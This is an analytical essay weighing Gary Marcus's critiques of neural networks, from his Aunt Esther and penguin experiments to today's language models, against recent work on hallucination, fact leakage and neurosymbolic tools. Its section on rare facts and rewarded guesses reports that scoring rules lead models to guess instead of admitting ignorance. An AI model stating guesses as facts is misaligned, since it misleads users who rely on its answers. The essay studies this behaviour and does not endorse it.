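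Language models no longer fit the description "decent solvers of already solved problems", an engineer's remark that Marcus quoted with approval in June 2025. Claude also could not have found this code on the web, so Marcus's reply about the Tower of Hanoi program does not apply here.

Marcus called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and more than two million lines of human-written formal mathematics. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive feat that did not generalize to much else. He had been less certain about OpenAI's results in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (October 2026), where he wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence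 or merely a clever use of Lean. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method and failure rate for anyone to tell.

The point about guidance is fair for Alpöge's proof but much weaker for results that came from one prompt. Lean rejects wrong proofs, and a model can use its error messages to try again, but Lean doesn't come up with the right steps. Marcus has a stronger argument that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where no program can check the answer.

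The proofs do not refute Marcus's 1998 result. A new theorem can consist entirely of familiar symbols and familiar kinds of steps, which would put it inside the training space as he defined it. But if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can lie inside that space, staying inside it is much less of a limitation than it seemed when the test was copying odd numbers. His modern claim about distributions holds up less well, unless he can specify the relevant distribution before the results come in.

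### Whether symbolic tools vindicate Marcus

Marcus also responds to the recent progress by arguing that much of it came from adding symbolic software to the models. His chief example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he described a 3,167-line component at its centre, largely a series of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and called this "massive vindication", pointing to his 2001 book. In a post on X that May, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and claimed vindication for everything he had said since 2001. Two weeks later, he extended the period to thirty years in another post.

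Marcus has a point, because people who expected larger networks alone to be enough did not predict that companies would surround them with so much conventional software, and he had argued for combining the two. But almost any large program contains thousands of if-then rules, so counting them does not show what made Claude Code good at programming. To find out, someone would have to run the same software with a weaker language model, and the same model with less software, and Marcus reports no such comparison.

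The vindication is also for a different argument from the one in the 2001 book, which was about symbol manipulation inside the mind. In Claude Code, programmers wrote the rules around the network, and the network decides what code to write. Lawchan asked why anyone should judge the network without its tools, since ordinary chatbots already come with a code interpreter. On that view, a model that recognizes when to write a program shows the kind of general intelligence that matters. Both sides agree that combining the network with code works, but they disagree about which part is responsible for the success.

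A robotics study from Tufts University comes closer to a fair test. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that Timothy Duggan and colleagues compared two robot-control models related to language models with a hybrid that included a symbolic planner. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better of the other two 34%. On a four-block version that none of them had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never finished. The experimenters knew which task was new to the models, as Marcus had in 1998. But he acknowledges that they had built the hybrid for this kind of task. Even the better of the other two models also failed about two-thirds of the time with three blocks, so their failure with four is not simply a failure to extrapolate.

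## The Aunt Esther experiment and invented facts about people

Marcus's warning about invented facts rests on a different experiment, described on page 94 of *The Algebraic Mind* in a chapter about how minds store structured knowledge. Marcus took a small network that had learned facts about 16 people and trained it on the new fact that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned this fact but also applied it to 11 of the other 15 people. The passage is the book's best support for his claim about hallucination.

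### How the lottery win spread

A note at the back of the book describes the network's design. Four input units encoded each person as a combination of features, and three hidden units connected these to four output units. Each output unit stood for a fact, such as liking the Red Sox, owning a Civic or having won the lottery. Marcus counted someone as a winner if the lottery unit's activation exceeded 0.5. That unit's average activation for the other 15 people rose from 0.009 before he taught the network about Esther to 0.657 afterwards.

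Unlike the odd numbers of 1998, these people were not new to the network. The win spread because the network stored every fact about every person in the same few connections. Let eₖ be the activation of hidden unit *k* for Esther and pₖ its activation for someone else. One training step on Esther's win then changes the total that reaches the lottery unit for the other person by:

η δ (1 + Σₖ eₖ pₖ)

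As before, η is the learning rate and δ is the lottery unit's share of the error. The sum is large when the two people activate the same hidden units. The 1 comes from a bias unit, an extra unit that is always on. (The formula leaves out the changes that the same step makes to the hidden units themselves.)

Suppose Esther's hidden activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and her sister Elaine's are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The bracket is 2.46 for Esther and 2.30 for Elaine, so Elaine's total rises almost as much as Esther's. For a very different person, with activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the bracket is still 1.26, about half of Esther's.

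Marcus blamed the shared hidden units, and they do explain what happens to Elaine. The formula suggests a second cause that he did not mention. The bias unit raises the total for everybody, and the second phase of training included no losers to lower it again. Some of the 11 false winners may therefore result from one-sided training rather than any resemblance to Esther.

### Penguins with gills

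Marcus's other example comes from a network by David Rumelhart and Peter Todd (1993), which learned simple facts about plants and animals. Given a subject and a relation, such as *robin* and *is a*, it produced the output *bird*. When it learned that an emu is a bird, it correctly inferred that an emu has feathers and wings. When it learned that a penguin is a bird that cannot fly, it inferred that a penguin is also a fish, with gills and scales as well as feathers. The animals in its earlier training were robins, canaries, sunfish and salmon, so the only ones that could not fly were fish.

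Further training on the penguin could make matters worse by causing the network to forget that other birds fly. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had named this problem catastrophic interference in 1989. Here new learning destroys an old truth, whereas it created a falsehood about Aunt Esther's relatives. Both errors occur because training changes connections that many facts share.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly had already solved this problem by mixing the new facts about penguins with the old ones during training, and the same network learned them all correctly. Marcus rejected this as a theory of human learning because each repetition of a new fact came with a rehearsal of all 56 old ones, and people do not learn that way. He also suspected that so much rehearsal would stop the network from making useful inferences, such as the one about the emu.

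The objection is reasonable for people but does not apply to language models. Developers train them on a mix of text from many sources, and the models still draw inferences like the one about the emu, so the Aunt Esther result is a poor guide to a model's main training. It better fits later stages, when developers often train the model further on a narrower set of examples.

### Who had described the problem before

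Marcus cites several people who had noticed the problem before him. Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart wrote in 1986 that a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably raise its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like them too. They regarded this automatic generalization as a strength, and Marcus called the Aunt Esther result its "inevitable downside". Rumelhart and Todd reported that their own network had trouble learning that penguins swim but are not fish.

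Donald Norman had already made the point about individuals in the same 1986 volumes. He observed that if John eats a sandwich and Helene eats a sandwich, a system has to treat these as different sandwiches. He wrote that networks of this type were good at handling the general properties of sandwiches but seemed to have much more trouble keeping individual ones apart. Marcus quoted the passage at length and said the same problems persisted.

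Marcus added a demonstration with people instead of penguins, and an argument that connected the two complaints. If shared storage causes facts about one individual to be applied to another, the mind probably stores facts about each individual separately.

### Two horses and a bear called Zavy

Chapter 5 develops that argument by distinguishing kinds from individuals. Most networks of the time had input units only for properties or categories. If a horse switches on units X, Y and Z, its twin switches on the same three, and so do both horses together. The network cannot distinguish one horse from the other, or one horse from two. Stronger activation for two horses would not help, because modellers normally used activation strength to represent confidence that a feature was present. Marcus calls this the two-horses problem and says it had been known for many years.

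People keep track of individuals separately, even when they look alike. Someone who lives alone with a three-legged dog sees a three-legged dog nearly every time they see a dog. They still believe that dogs typically have four legs, because they count each dog once, however often they see it.

In a 1998 experiment, Cristina Sorrentino showed three-year-olds a stuffed bear in a colourful bib and said, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib and put the bib on an identical bear in the first one's old place. When she asked which one was Zavy, the children pointed to the original bear. Children who had heard "a zavy", which makes the word a common noun, accepted both bears.

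Marcus gave a similar task to a network with eight input units, four hidden units and four output units. Its *zavy* unit reached 0.930 for the impostor and only 0.797 for the real Zavy, because the impostor had the bib and position that the network had learned to associate with the name. This result was almost inevitable, since the network's input didn't show the bears moving and it had no means of following them. Marcus admitted that nobody had claimed such a network could track individuals. The test does show, as he intended, that something was missing.

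A transformer is better equipped for part of this task because it represents each token of its input separately. John's sandwich and Helene's sandwich in a prompt do not have to share one set of units. The chapter's criticism applies more directly to what a model learned in training, because facts about millions of people share the same weights.

### A separate record for each person

Marcus's remedy was a mental database with a record for each individual. An address book would be too rigid, because it has the same columns for everyone. A person who has just heard of Pokémon cards can immediately remember that their sister owns 11. He therefore proposed storing each fact separately, as a small structure he called a treelet. Every individual would have a permanent code, like a social security number, so that we could keep track of a friend who changed his name from Samuel to Mark.

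The proposal concerns memory, not text generation. The network in the Aunt Esther experiment produced only a number on a unit that Marcus had labelled. The book's glossary and subject index have no entry for hallucination, confabulation or fabrication. Its concluding chapter lists the areas in which the networks failed: word inflection, the learning of artificial languages, object permanence and object tracking.

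Two remarks in chapter 4 nevertheless come close to what Marcus says today. One concerns Elman's next-word network, which gave nearly the same internal state to "John burns house" and "Mary burns house". Marcus explained that the network grouped sentences by what was likely to follow them, not by what they meant, so it could lose track of who had done what. This resembles his present account of Harry Shearer, in which the words that tend to follow a type of person displace the facts about him. But both of Elman's sentences ended there, so retaining the name would not have helped the network predict anything. A model trained on whole articles often needs the name to predict later text.

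Marcus also made a more general remark, that in networks which store all their facts together there is "no difference between retrieving a known fact and retrieving an inferred fact". With treelets, a separate mechanism would have to infer anything not already stored. He now makes nearly the same complaint in *Humans versus Machines*, where he writes that a language model's true and false statements come from the same process. The earlier remark comes closer than anything else in the chapter to describing hallucination, but Marcus did not predict that a machine would state its inferences as facts.

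### Henrietta the chicken

Marcus's favourite hallucination is ChatGPT's false claim in 2023 that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. According to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings*, Tim Spalding had asked ChatGPT for a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet. Because the request implied that Marcus had a pet, ChatGPT was more likely to invent one.

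Marcus guesses that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a children's book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. If so, the model attributed a fact connected with one Gary to another, much as Esther's win was attributed to Elaine. The Shearer biography, which called an American actor British, is more like the penguin case. In all these cases, what a system has learned about some individuals affects its answer about a similar one.

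The two errors differ in some ways. Marcus produced the lottery error by training the network on a single fact, and nothing suggests that anyone had recently trained ChatGPT on Henrietta. The lottery network also only transferred to other people a fact that was true of someone. The Shearer biography named his *Spinal Tap* character "David Stanhill", who, as far as Marcus and Shearer know, does not exist. Interference between stored facts may explain why the model lost the real name, but not why it supplied another instead of leaving the name out.

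### Facts that leak in language models

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran the closest modern counterpart to the Aunt Esther experiment. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, they taught language models 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and checked what else changed. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model said that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

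They measured the leak by comparing the probability of the new word before and after training:

priming score = average of (P after ÷ P before)

The average covers prompts that are unrelated to the text except in theme, such as other questions about colours. The leak was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, as one would expect if it depends on similarity. The leak was strong mainly when the new word had been surprising, with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training. The pattern held for the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

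An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), found the same effect with numbers. After a model learned the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, it used 79 in answers about how fast and how far mammals run.

These results support Marcus's mechanism and show that ordinary mixing does not always prevent it. Sun and colleagues put each new text into 20 to 40 successive batches of eight examples, so seven-eighths of the training was on other material. This is still far from the 1995 cure, because the other examples did not rehearse what the model knew about sand and water.

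Two methods cut the leak by 50% to 95%, and the models still learned the new text. One discarded the largest changes to the weights and kept the rest. The other rewrote the text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually.

Other researchers have studied invented people, whose facts cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used artificial biographies, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model began to hallucinate about unfamiliar people at the same time as it learned facts about familiar ones. Later training on new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the earlier ones, which is catastrophic interference in a modern design.

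### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, explains hallucination without relying on facts interfering with one another. It considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. It shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a model that has had only its main training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a guide to how many were never seen.

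Their result assumes training data without errors, so it supports Marcus's statement that hallucinations would occur "even with perfect data". But the cause in their result is missing information. A database with a separate record for each person would lack the same birthdays, but it would return a blank instead of an invented date.

Kalai and colleagues then asked why later training does not teach models to leave the blank empty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the average score only when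 the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Training examples can also teach a model to guess. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes how a model trained to write biographies learns to make baseless statements about people if the sample biographies contain facts it does not know. That would account for "David Stanhill" better than interference does, because it explains why the model makes something up when it lacks the fact.

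### Whether a model can tell whom it knows

Two studies suggest that a model can learn when to stop inferring, which it could not do if known and inferred facts were indistinguishable inside the network. In one, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals in Google's Gemma models that marked a name as familiar or unfamiliar. Artificially strengthening the "familiar" signal made the models invent facts about people who did not exist, while strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal made them decline questions about well-known people.

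Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, but recognizing a name switched that default off. This sometimes happened even when the model lacked the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that other people had written.

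These findings count against the sentence about known and inferred facts, at least in its strict form, because networks trained by back-propagation learned part of the distinction without anyone building it in. But they also partly support Marcus. In terms of his address book, the model can detect that it has an entry for Karpathy but not whether a particular line of the entry is empty. The error also fits Marcus's pattern, since the model credited Karpathy with the work of others in his field.

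Records alone would not solve the problem, however. In May 2025 Marcus cited a test in which models answered 60 questions about CNN articles they were given and still hallucinated between 15% and 60% of the time. He offered this as proof of how bad the models were, but a missing record cannot explain these errors, because the articles were in the prompt.

### How often current models guess

In 2001 Marcus called overgeneralization "inevitable" in networks like the one in the Aunt Esther experiment, and in 2025 he called hallucination an "inherent problem" of neural networks. Published tests count against these claims if they mean that every such model must be equally prone to stating falsehoods. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions, and what it calls the hallucination rate varies widely between models.

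The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. This differs from the share of all answers that are false. If one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and guesses on 60% of the rest, it gives 18 false answers. Another that gets only 20 right and guesses on 25% of the rest gives 20 false answers, despite its much lower rate.

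Wide differences between models are hard to explain if the way networks store facts alone determines how often they invent them. The differences fit better with Kalai and colleagues' view that much depends on whether developers reward guessing. Marcus could fairly reply that even a cautious model sometimes guesses wrongly, and that a model which declines to answer may still have muddled facts in its weights. Declining to answer would have kept "David Stanhill" out of Shearer's biography, but the model would have needed a correct memory or a reliable source to name Derek Smalls.
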